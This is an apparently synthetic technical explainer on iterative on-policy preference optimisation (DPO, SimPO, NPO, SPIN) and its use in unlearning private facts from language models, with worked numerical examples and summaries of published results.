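# Iterative on-policy preference optimisation: training a language model against its own unwanted outputs

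## Preference pairs, their losses and where the answers come from

Iterative on-policy preference optimisation trains a language model in repeated rounds. In each round, the current model answers a set of prompts, its answers go into pairs of a better and a worse answer, and an update makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Developers mostly use the method to make models more helpful or better at mathematics. They can also use it to remove something a model learned in training, such as a private fact it should no longer reveal.

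A language model is, mathematically, a probability distribution over texts. Given a prompt $x$, it gives every possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, which it builds up one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The product of the token probabilities gets very small for long answers, so the training losses use its logarithm, which is a sum over tokens. An answer with a log-probability of −2 turns up in about one sample out of seven, and one with a log-probability of −12 in about six out of a million.

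The simplest way to change these probabilities is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and minimise $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, averaged over the collection, which raises the probability of those answers. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), every token of every demonstration gets the same coefficient, 1. No term in the loss directly lowers the probability of a particular answer, so other answers lose probability only because the total must stay at one.

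One more quantity recurs throughout. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution $p$ lies from another, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree, and it grows when $p$ puts probability on texts that are rare under $q$. The order of $p$ and $q$ matters. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the divergence with the data as $p$ and the model as $q$. Preference training usually penalises the divergence with the model as $p$ and an earlier copy of the model as $q$, which keeps the model from producing text that the earlier copy would hardly ever produce.

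### The DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method for using such pairs, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers as people would. They then train the language model to maximise this score minus a penalty, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

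Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces both stages with a single loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution of the penalised problem, in which the best model is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ for a reward $r$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

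The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute in practice, but it depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only the two models and the pair, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

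Each log-ratio measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since the reference model was frozen. The margin $m$ is the difference between the two log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$. The sigmoid $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ converts this margin into the probability of the observed preference under the model's implied reward.

A gradient update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, with both pushes multiplied by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ is one half at the start, when the model still equals its reference, and shrinks towards zero as the model learns the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

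The coefficient $\beta$ was introduced to scale the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the DPO loss, it sets how far the log-ratios of the two answers must separate before the pair's gradient weight becomes small. The weight falls below 0.02 at a gap of about 40 when $\beta = 0.1$ and about 8 when $\beta = 0.5$, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference. DPO has no separate KL term. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model.

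For example, one question from a set about invented authors asks for the full name of a male author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992. The model has learned that this is Wei-Jun Chen, and the aim is to make it forget. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) gives a counterfactual answer, a plausible one with the facts changed, that names Shun-Lin Kao. Here the counterfactual answer is the chosen one and the true name is the rejected one. The log-probabilities below are made up for illustration, with $\beta = 0.1$.

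| Moment in training | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Margin $m$ | Loss | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (model = reference) | −12 | −2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Early | −10 | −4 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Answers equally likely | −7 | −7 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Late | −1 | −31 | 4.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the second row the margin is already positive, so the model ranks the pair correctly by DPO's measure, but the true name is still about 400 times likelier than the substitute. DPO rewards change relative to the reference, so if the reference strongly favours the wrong answer, that answer can still be much likelier after the margin turns positive.

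The loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. If the two log-probabilities had been −22 and −52, the margin would still be 4.0 and the loss would be the same as in the last row, even though the chosen answer would be about 22,000 times less likely than at the start. Many training recipes therefore add a likelihood term, which is the supervised loss on the chosen answer.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out where the loss leads if training reaches its minimum. Assuming that chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the result is

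$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Training makes an answer more probable when it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, and a small $\beta$ exaggerates the ratio between the two frequencies. The formula holds whether or not human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. This matters for unlearning, where the label on each answer usually reflects a rule rather than a person's preference.

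### SimPO, a loss without a reference model

SimPO keeps the pair and the sigmoid but drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The score of an answer is now its average log-probability per token. The fixed margin $\gamma$ demands that the chosen answer beat the rejected one by a set amount. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5, and they found that text quality first improves and then degrades as $\gamma$ grows. The averaging is there because longer answers have lower total log-probabilities. When they removed it, the model drifted towards longer and worse text.

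Suppose both answers in the worked pair are 20 tokens long, with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ for SimPO. Then SimPO and DPO multiply their weights by the same factor, 0.1, so the weights are directly comparable. Over the four rows, SimPO's weight is 0.88, 0.83, 0.73 and 0.12, while DPO's is 0.50, 0.40, 0.27 and 0.02. While the true name is still the likelier answer, SimPO's weight is about twice DPO's. SimPO compares the answers' probabilities under the current model, without reference to the starting model. The gap between the two measures also appears outside this invented example. Meng and colleagues report that after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of their training pairs.

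SimPO needs no reference model, which is useful for unlearning. Li and colleagues chose it partly because a reference model may still encode the association that training is meant to remove. Doing without a reference model also saves memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that a second copy of a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 to 140 gigabytes.

The same guide warns that without a reference model, the trained model has more freedom to drift or collapse, and that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive. Meng and colleagues still measured a low KL divergence from the starting model, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of large models. Unlearning can't rely on varied data, because its pairs deliberately cover a narrow set of facts, so another term in the loss has to protect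 everything else the model knows.

### Where the answers come from

Either loss can be applied to answers written by people, by another model or by the model being trained. On-policy answers are sampled from the model being trained, either as it is now or as it was at the start of the current round ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model). In offline training, developers collect the pairs once, before training, and never regenerate them.

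Whether training is on-policy therefore depends on the data, not the loss. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) compares on-policy and off-policy data fairly by running the same DPO loss on each. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, likewise treat on-policy sampling and the "negative gradient", which explicitly lowers the probability of some answers, as separate properties of a method. Of the two, offline DPO has only the negative gradient, repeated supervised training on a model's own best answers has only on-policy sampling, and the iterative training described here has both.

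Offline data can still start out close to the model's own outputs. In the standard DPO recipe, the supervised model that later serves as the reference generates the pairs and people label them, although developers often reuse public datasets instead. In some experiments, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a reward model, and kept the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. They did this once and described the setup as "closer to" on-policy. The answers come from the current model at the first update, but later updates use answers from an increasingly outdated version of it.

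Training can be more or less on-policy. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies this by using one copy of the model to write answers and another to train, and overwriting the first with the second every $s$ updates. At $s = 1$, every update uses answers from the latest model. At $s = \infty$, the copy that writes answers never changes, and training is offline. The paper also tests values of 5, 10 and 100. When training runs in rounds, with the model working through the whole set of prompts before answering them again, $s$ is the number of updates in a round. Taking a second training step on the same answer is also slightly off-policy, because the first step has changed the model.

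The two answers in a pair can also come from different sources. In the unlearning version of the loop, the chosen answer can stay the same in every round, while the rejected answer is always a new sample.

### Unlearning, and what counts as a leak

Unlearning means training a model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. The forget set holds the examples to unlearn, and the retain set holds the examples to keep. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal outcome as a model trained only on the retain set. Retraining a large model from scratch for every deletion request costs too much, so practical methods fine-tune the existing model to try to approximate that outcome.

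The benchmark *TOFU* (2024) makes that ideal practical to check. It has 20 questions and answers for each of 200 invented authors. Because these authors do not appear in any model's earlier training data, researchers can train one copy of a model on the full set and another on everything except the forget set, then compare the two. The standard tasks remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. TOFU is still widely used, for instance in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026).

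Gradient ascent, the most direct method, is supervised fine-tuning with the sign reversed. Training minimises $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ on the forget set, which lowers the probability of the unwanted answers. The log-probability has no lower bound, and the gradient does not weaken once the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the TOFU data, forgetting was best at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated sharply, and their models ended up writing gibberish. A common remedy, which *TOFU* calls gradient difference, adds an ordinary supervised loss on the retain set. In the same experiment, forgetting with this method also peaked at the sixth step and then declined.

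Negative preference optimisation (NPO) repairs the loss itself. Zhang and colleagues treat each forget-set example as a preference pair with only a rejected answer, and delete the chosen answer's term from DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, $2\pi^\beta/(\pi^\beta + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^\beta)$. It equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. If the log-probability of the true name in the worked pair falls from −2 to −31 at $\beta = 0.1$, NPO's weight drops to about 0.10, while gradient ascent's stays at 1. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the two methods coincide. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting parameters grows linearly with the number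 of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. The model can still collapse under NPO, but more slowly.

NPO's loss also does not specify what the model should answer instead, as *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes. Restoring the chosen answer provides that target, which may be a refusal such as "I don't know" or a counterfactual like the one naming Shun-Lin Kao.

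A leak is an output, or a passage in a reasoning trace, that still shows the information or behaviour training is meant to remove. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) extended TOFU with such traces. One of its examples asks which award the invented author Xin Lee Williams won for the book *The City That Crumbled*. If a model trained to forget this replies that the book earned the Northern Star Award, the answer leaks. If the trace contains "One that comes to mind is the Northern Star Award" but the final answer is "I don't know", only the trace leaks.

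The second case is common when training covers only the answers. Yoon and colleagues replaced the answers in the forget set with refusals and left the traces out of the loss. On a scale where 1 means complete forgetting, the model trained to forget 1% of the data scored 0.92 on its answers and 0.08 on its traces. A language model graded the traces, with instructions to count hints and partial reconstructions as leaks and to score each trace between 0 and 1. *REDaCT* (2026) instead uses a detector that labels each sentence of the trace as a leak or not, and then checks the final answer separately.

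## The loop, round by round

DPO and SimPO both take a set of preference pairs as given. Iterative training puts either loss inside a loop that makes new pairs as the model changes. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, usually one that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, and $\pi_t$ the model after $t$ rounds. One round turns $\pi_t$ into $\pi_{t+1}$:

1. Sample from the current model. The training prompts go in, and one or more answers to each prompt come out. Developers choose how many answers to draw (the recipes below range from one to 30) and the temperature, a setting that makes the draws more varied when it is high and more predictable when it is low. They also decide whether to reuse the same prompts every round.
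2. Score the answers, or check them for something unwanted. The answers go in, and each comes out with a score or a label. The scorer can be a reward model, a language model acting as judge, a comparison with a known correct answer, or a detector for leaks. Some versions skip this step and treat every sample as the worse answer.
3. Build the pairs. The labelled answers go in and preference pairs come out. A common rule takes the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and drops prompts where the scores tie. Developers decide how many pairs a prompt may contribute, and what to do when all its samples are good or all are bad.
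4. Update the model. The pairs, a set of starting weights and a reference model go in, and $\pi_{t+1}$ comes out. Besides the loss and the learning rate, developers choose whether to mix in pairs from earlier rounds, and whether to continue from $\pi_t$ or go back to $\pi_0$ and train again on the newer pairs.
5. Replace the reference model with $\pi_{t+1}$, or keep the old one. SimPO has no reference model, so this step disappears.
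6. Go back to step 1, or stop. Most published recipes fix the number of rounds in advance, usually between two and five.

If a round shrinks to a single update, the method usually goes by the name online DPO.

The choice of starting weights in step 4 can determine whether changes build up across rounds. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested both options on a small open model, using invented personas such as a misanthropic one. The trait could grow stronger when each round continued from the previous round's model, but it did not when each round restarted from the initial model. In both set-ups the reference was the model that the round started from, so the difference came from the weights and the data they produced. This suggests continuing from $\pi_t$ if each round is meant to build on earlier ones in removing a behaviour, although unwanted side effects can build up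 in the same way.

Methods differ in whether they replace the reference model between rounds. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to describe the internal features of other models, replaces the reference after its first round, while *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) keeps the same one throughout. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that replacing the reference changes the objective. If noisy preferences have already skewed $\pi_t$, the next round measures change from that faulty baseline and can carry the error forward.

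### Both answers sampled, then sorted

In the more common design, the current model writes both the chosen and the rejected answer. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) applied this design to mathematics, where answers are easy to sort. They started from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with about 7,500 for training.

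In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions to every problem, or roughly 225,000 in all. A program compared only the final number in each solution with the known answer, so a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning counted as correct. Pang and colleagues then matched correct solutions with wrong ones, up to ten pairs per problem. A problem without any wrong solutions dropped out of that round. To cover problems that the model never solved, they added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct ones. Each round produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

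The loss is DPO plus a likelihood term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $y_w$ includes both the reasoning and the final answer. Pang and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Each round started from the previous round's model, which also served as the reference model. They used the same method, with small changes, on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems). The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

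| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | not run |
| MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | not run |

Most of the gain comes in the first round, and the fourth adds almost nothing. This is partly because the prompts never change, and partly because the model makes fewer mistakes each round, which leaves fewer pairs to train on. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 to 5,000 because the model stopped giving wrong answers to many questions. Pang and colleagues raised the temperature in later rounds (from 0.8 to 1.3 on GSM8K) to try to get enough wrong solutions. Pairs should also become scarce when the loop is used to remove a leak, since a prompt that leaks once in a thousand samples will usually produce no rejected answer among 30.

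A second round also adds training data, which could explain the improvement by itself. To check this, Pang and colleagues sampled extra solutions and ran a single round on twice as many pairs. Accuracy reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two ordinary rounds. So about 3 of the 5 points gained in the second round came from sampling and training again with the improved model.

DPO trained on the first round's GSM8K pairs reached 73.1% with the likelihood term and 61.8% without it. Plain DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning on the human-written solutions, which reached 63.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers before plain DPO did not help (60.3%). The cause seems to be that the DPO loss depends only on the margin between chosen and rejected solutions. Without the likelihood term, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during training even as the margin kept growing,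 whereas it rose with the term.

The rejected solutions mattered too. When Pang and colleagues trained on the chosen solutions alone, with the ordinary supervised loss, accuracy reached only 65.2%. This training raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones, presumably because the two share most of their wording.

This evidence covers one base model and a single round, and the benefit varies. On ARC, the term added only 2 points to plain DPO from the same starting model. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that it helped mainly when the supervised model was substantially underfitted, meaning it had not yet learned its training data well. In that paper, 200 steps into the third round, log-probabilities averaged −126 for chosen answers and −222 for rejected ones with the term, and −166 and −350 without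 it. The term therefore kept the chosen answers more likely, but it also left the rejected answers much more likely. This hardly matters for mathematics, but it could be a real drawback for unlearning, where the aim is to suppress the rejected answer.

Because few tasks have an answer key, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model judge its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. The average grades determined which answers were chosen and rejected. They ran two such rounds, training the model with DPO on 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second.

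GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those from GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate rose from 9.9% after the supervised stage to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The model also became slightly better at judging answers, with its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rising from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although the loop added no new grading examples. But the average length of its answers more than doubled, from 1,092 to 2,552, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for some of the wins. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

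A judge that improves along with the model also shares the model's blind spots. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which an answer's score is its log-probability under the current model. Each round then makes likely answers even more likely relative to unlikely ones. If a model confidently gives out a private fact, this would reinforce the leak, so unlearning needs a judge with an outside standard of what counts as a leak.

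### A fixed chosen answer against fresh samples

The other design keeps the chosen answer for each prompt and regenerates only the rejected one. CiPO, the source of the Wei-Jun Chen example, uses this design for unlearning. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known general version, SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning. SPIN needs only an ordinary supervised dataset of prompts with good answers. In each round, the model answers every prompt once, and SPIN pairs that answer, as the rejected one, with the dataset's answer, as the chosen one, without scoring either.

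Chen and colleagues describe each round as a game between two versions of the same model. The opponent, $\pi_t$, writes answers, and the main player, the model in training, has to tell them from the dataset's answers. Training widens the gap between the scores that a function $f$ gives to the two kinds of answer. The next opponent should then write answers that $f$ scores highly while staying close to $\pi_t$. With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ to keep it close, this is the problem from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, with $f$ as the reward and $\pi_t$ as the reference model.

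Restricting $f$ to the form $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_t)$ merges the two moves of the game into one, because the model $\pi$ that best separates the answers is also the next opponent. With a logistic loss, the training objective becomes the DPO loss, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and the previous round's model as the reference.

#### Where training stops

Chen and colleagues proved that this process stops if and only if the model matches the distribution of the target answers, $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$. The proof covers any loss $\ell(m)$ of the margin $m$ that is convex, never increases and is falling at $m = 0$. It assumes that the model can represent the target distribution.

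Suppose first that $\pi_t = \pi_{\mathrm{data}}$. Chosen and rejected answers then come from the same distribution, so swapping them makes no difference on average. The expected loss of any candidate model is therefore the average of $\ell(m)$ and $\ell(-m)$. Because $\ell$ is convex, this average cannot be lower than $\ell(0)$, the loss of the current model, so no update can reduce the expected loss.

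Now suppose that the two distributions differ, and take $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ itself as the candidate for the next model. At $\lambda = 0$ its loss is $\ell(0)$, the same as for standing still. As $\lambda$ increases from zero, the loss changes at the rate

$$\ell'(0)\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{data}} \,\|\, \pi_t) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{data}})\right]$$

Both divergences are positive and $\ell'(0)$ is negative, so moving to the target lowers the loss when $\lambda$ is small enough, and training does not stop.

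The theorem identifies the resting point, but it does not guarantee that the rounds lead there. For the logistic loss, Chen and colleagues also worked out the exact result of a fully solved round. It is the formula of Pan and colleagues with the target answers as chosen, and with $\pi_t$ as both the source of the rejected answers and the reference:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

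At $\lambda = 1$, the model would reach the target in a single round. At smaller values it overshoots. For any two answers, a fully solved round multiplies the gap between the model's log-odds and the target's by $1 - 1/\lambda$. Chen and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ in their first three rounds, which gives a factor of −9, and 5.0 in the last, which gives 0.8, so the gap shrinks steadily. Their low learning rate and two passes over the data presumably ended each early round well short of the full solution, but the formula still gives some idea why SPIN can become unstable.

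The theorem concerns a whole distribution of good answers, but in practice a dataset often has just one answer per prompt. A model with that single answer as its entire target could match it only by writing the same text every time. Until then, SPIN keeps rejecting samples, including harmless paraphrases of the chosen answer. Using a detector to reject only leaking samples avoids this.

#### The original results

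Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 50,000 prompts from the model's own supervised training data. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's pairs, which doubled the training set. The average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 60.8 after the first round, then to 62.1, 63.0 and 63.2 after the next three. Another epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset instead lowered the score to 57.2. Offline DPO on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 reached 61.3. Training longer within the first round did not match the result of the second round.

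Scores rose from 26.8 to 39.0 on GSM8K and from 43.7 to 54.9 on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, but slipped from 60.9 to 60.0 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Chen and colleagues call the target answers human, but the dataset consists of conversations generated with OpenAI's models, so SPIN was bringing a small model closer to the output of a stronger one. They note that a fixed target limits what the method can achieve.

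### One prompt through two rounds

Chen and colleagues print the answers that successive models gave to the same prompt. One prompt quotes two instructions for visitors, one to go straight to Poppelsdorfer Allee 45 to sign in and the other to find a big lecture hall at the old site of the Mathematical Institute, at Wegelerstr. 10 in Bonn. It asks whether these are the same location. The dataset's answer, which is the chosen one in every round, is that they are different. The two rounds below assume that the printed answers were the training samples.

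In round 1, the starting model $\pi_0$ generates a short, wrong reply that the two places are the same. This reply becomes the rejected answer, and the update produces $\pi_1$. The reply from $\pi_1$ is still yes, but it adds a story that the institute has moved and changed its name, and that people still call its former building the old site.

In round 2, this longer reply becomes the rejected answer. The earlier pair stays in the training set, so the prompt now contributes two pairs. After the update, $\pi_2$ answers that the locations are different and correctly describes what happens at each.

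After the first round, the model still made the mistake, but in a different form. The second round could use the new version, with the story, as the rejected response, whereas offline training would have had only the short "yes". These are single samples, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't prove that the second pair caused the correction.

The same prompt shows what replacing the reference model does. Suppose that round 1 raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 10 and lowered that of the short "yes" by 12, while the longer reply became likelier by 5. These numbers are invented, with $\beta = 0.1$. At the start of round 2, the gradient weights are:

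| Rejected answer in the pair | Weight with $\pi_0$ kept as reference | Weight with $\pi_1$ as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Short "yes" | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| "Yes" with the invented story | 0.38 | 0.50 |

If the original model is kept as the reference, the pair that the model has mostly learned gets little weight, and training concentrates on the new mistake. If the reference is replaced with the model from the start of the round, every margin starts again from zero, so both pairs start with the same weight. The model can then move further in total, because each round limits only the distance from that round's starting point. This helps when a behaviour is hard to remove, but it also weakens the constraint that kept the model close to the original and preserved its other abilities.

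A growing margin also does not prove that the behaviour has changed. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes an attempt to train a one-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests, with good refusals as the chosen answers and the model's own harmful replies as the rejected ones. After two rounds of DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, the model was no safer. The paper's proposed explanation is that the margin compares two complete, given texts, whereas a model writing freely has to begin the refusal by itself. If its first token already leads towards compliance, the improved ranking may never affect its answer. This is a single small model with little data, but checking fresh samples after each round takes little extra work, since the next round needs them anyway.

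### From 2023 to current practice

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "iterative DPO" in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, but their main proposal was a different loss, the pairwise cringe loss. For every token of a rejected answer, this loss picks another token to which the model assigns a high probability and raises that probability relative to the rejected token's. A gate switches the loss off once the chosen answer is much more likely than the rejected one. They first trained on existing human preferences, then sampled four answers per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. They then restarted from the supervised model and trained on the old and new pairs together.

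On an instruction-following benchmark, the second round raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model from 50.2% to 53.6% with DPO, and from 52.0% to 54.7% with the cringe loss. That round also added 20,000 new prompts, so we can't credit the gains to resampling alone.

Xu and colleagues also used the method to reduce repetition in GPT-2, a small early language model. Its answers contained about 15 repeated three-word sequences each, compared with 0.9 in human text. A program detected the repeats, and the repetitive outputs became the rejected answers. The same model then generated the chosen answers with repetition blocked. One round with the cringe loss cut the number of repeats to 1.4 per answer. In this experiment, a simple, reliable detector defined the unwanted behaviour. The unlearning version of the loop is meant to reproduce that situation for private facts.

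SPIN and self-rewarding models followed within weeks, in January 2024. In the same year, Guo and colleagues introduced online AI feedback, which drops the long rounds. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current model writes two answers at each training step, and another language model picks the better one. This made labels cheap enough to collect continuously.

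*Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of small open models, uses online DPO as the last stage of training, after reinforcement learning. For the reasoning models, it removes the thinking text before a reward model scores the answers. This works for polishing replies, but the reward model would miss a leak that appears only in the reasoning trace. The loop can also run in longer rounds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses five such rounds, with two answers per prompt sampled at a temperature of 0.9.

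Other developers still train offline. *Olmo 3* (2025) pairs good answers with much worse ones, on the view that the gap in quality matters more than the quality of either answer. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) uses the same kind of dataset, with reasoning traces from a 32-billion-parameter model as the chosen answers and traces from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as the rejected ones. Neither answer comes from the model in training. *Deep-Reporter* (2026) is only partly offline, since it pairs 8,000 human-curated traces with the model's own attempts, as in a single round of SPIN.

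One reason to stay offline is that iterative training takes more computation. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) attributes the heavy computation of iterative DPO to generating and labelling answers again in every round. The amount depends heavily on the design. SPIN draws one answer per prompt and needs no labels. On a machine with eight GPUs, Chen and colleagues spent about an hour and a half per round generating answers, compared with more than four hours of training in the first round and almost nine in each later one.

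## What changes when the rejected answers are fresh

When training makes a leak less likely, the probability it loses moves to other answers, some of which may also be leaks. Suppose a model answers a question about a private fact in one of four ways. Leak A, which states the fact, has a probability of 0.60, and leak B, which rewords it, has 0.25. A safe answer C has 0.10, and other text D has 0.05. For simplicity, the example leaves out the chosen answer and considers only how training lowers the probability of the rejected one.

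Most samples in the first round are A, so training rejects A and lowers its probability to 0.06. If the other three answers keep their relative proportions, each becomes 2.35 times as likely. In the second round the model mostly gives B, and training lowers its probability to 0.05.

| Answer | Start | After rejecting A | After rejecting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (leak) | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| B (reworded leak) | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
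| C (safe answer) | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| D (other text) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Total leakage | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.19 |

After the first round, A is ten times rarer, but total leakage has fallen only from 0.85 to 0.65, because most of the probability A lost has moved to B. Training longer on the same rejected answer would hardly help, since the model would still give B 62.5% of the time even if it never gave A. The rejected answer is stale because the model now mostly leaks by giving B. A fixed dataset that also contained B would do better, but its developers would have to anticipate every rewording or happen to sample it while it was still rare.

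The second round removes most of the remaining leakage, but A's probability goes back up from 0.06 to 0.14 because A gains some of what B lost. So a suppressed answer can return when a later round suppresses something else. This is one reason to keep earlier pairs in the training set, as SPIN does, or to run a third round, in which most of the leaked answers would be A.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, found the same pattern in a real model. They used NPO to make a one-billion-parameter Llama model forget 10% of the TOFU data. One question is about the language in which the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes, and the original answer is that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, the benchmark's probability score for that answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and a measure of word overlap fell from 1.00 to 0.20. By both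 measures the unlearning appeared to have worked, but the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English." They propose sampling answers that the model gives with high confidence and suppressing those along with the original text. They report that this method makes the model forget more thoroughly than earlier methods do on TOFU and two other benchmarks.

The four-answer example is too pessimistic in one respect, because training on one answer also changes the probability of similar answers. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, took a single DPO step on one pair and found that an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that paraphrases of a rejected answer also lose probability, but more slowly.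 Rejecting A would therefore usually pull B's probability down a little, offsetting part of B's gain. In the Hsiao Yun-Hwa case, this effect was evidently too small to cancel the gain.

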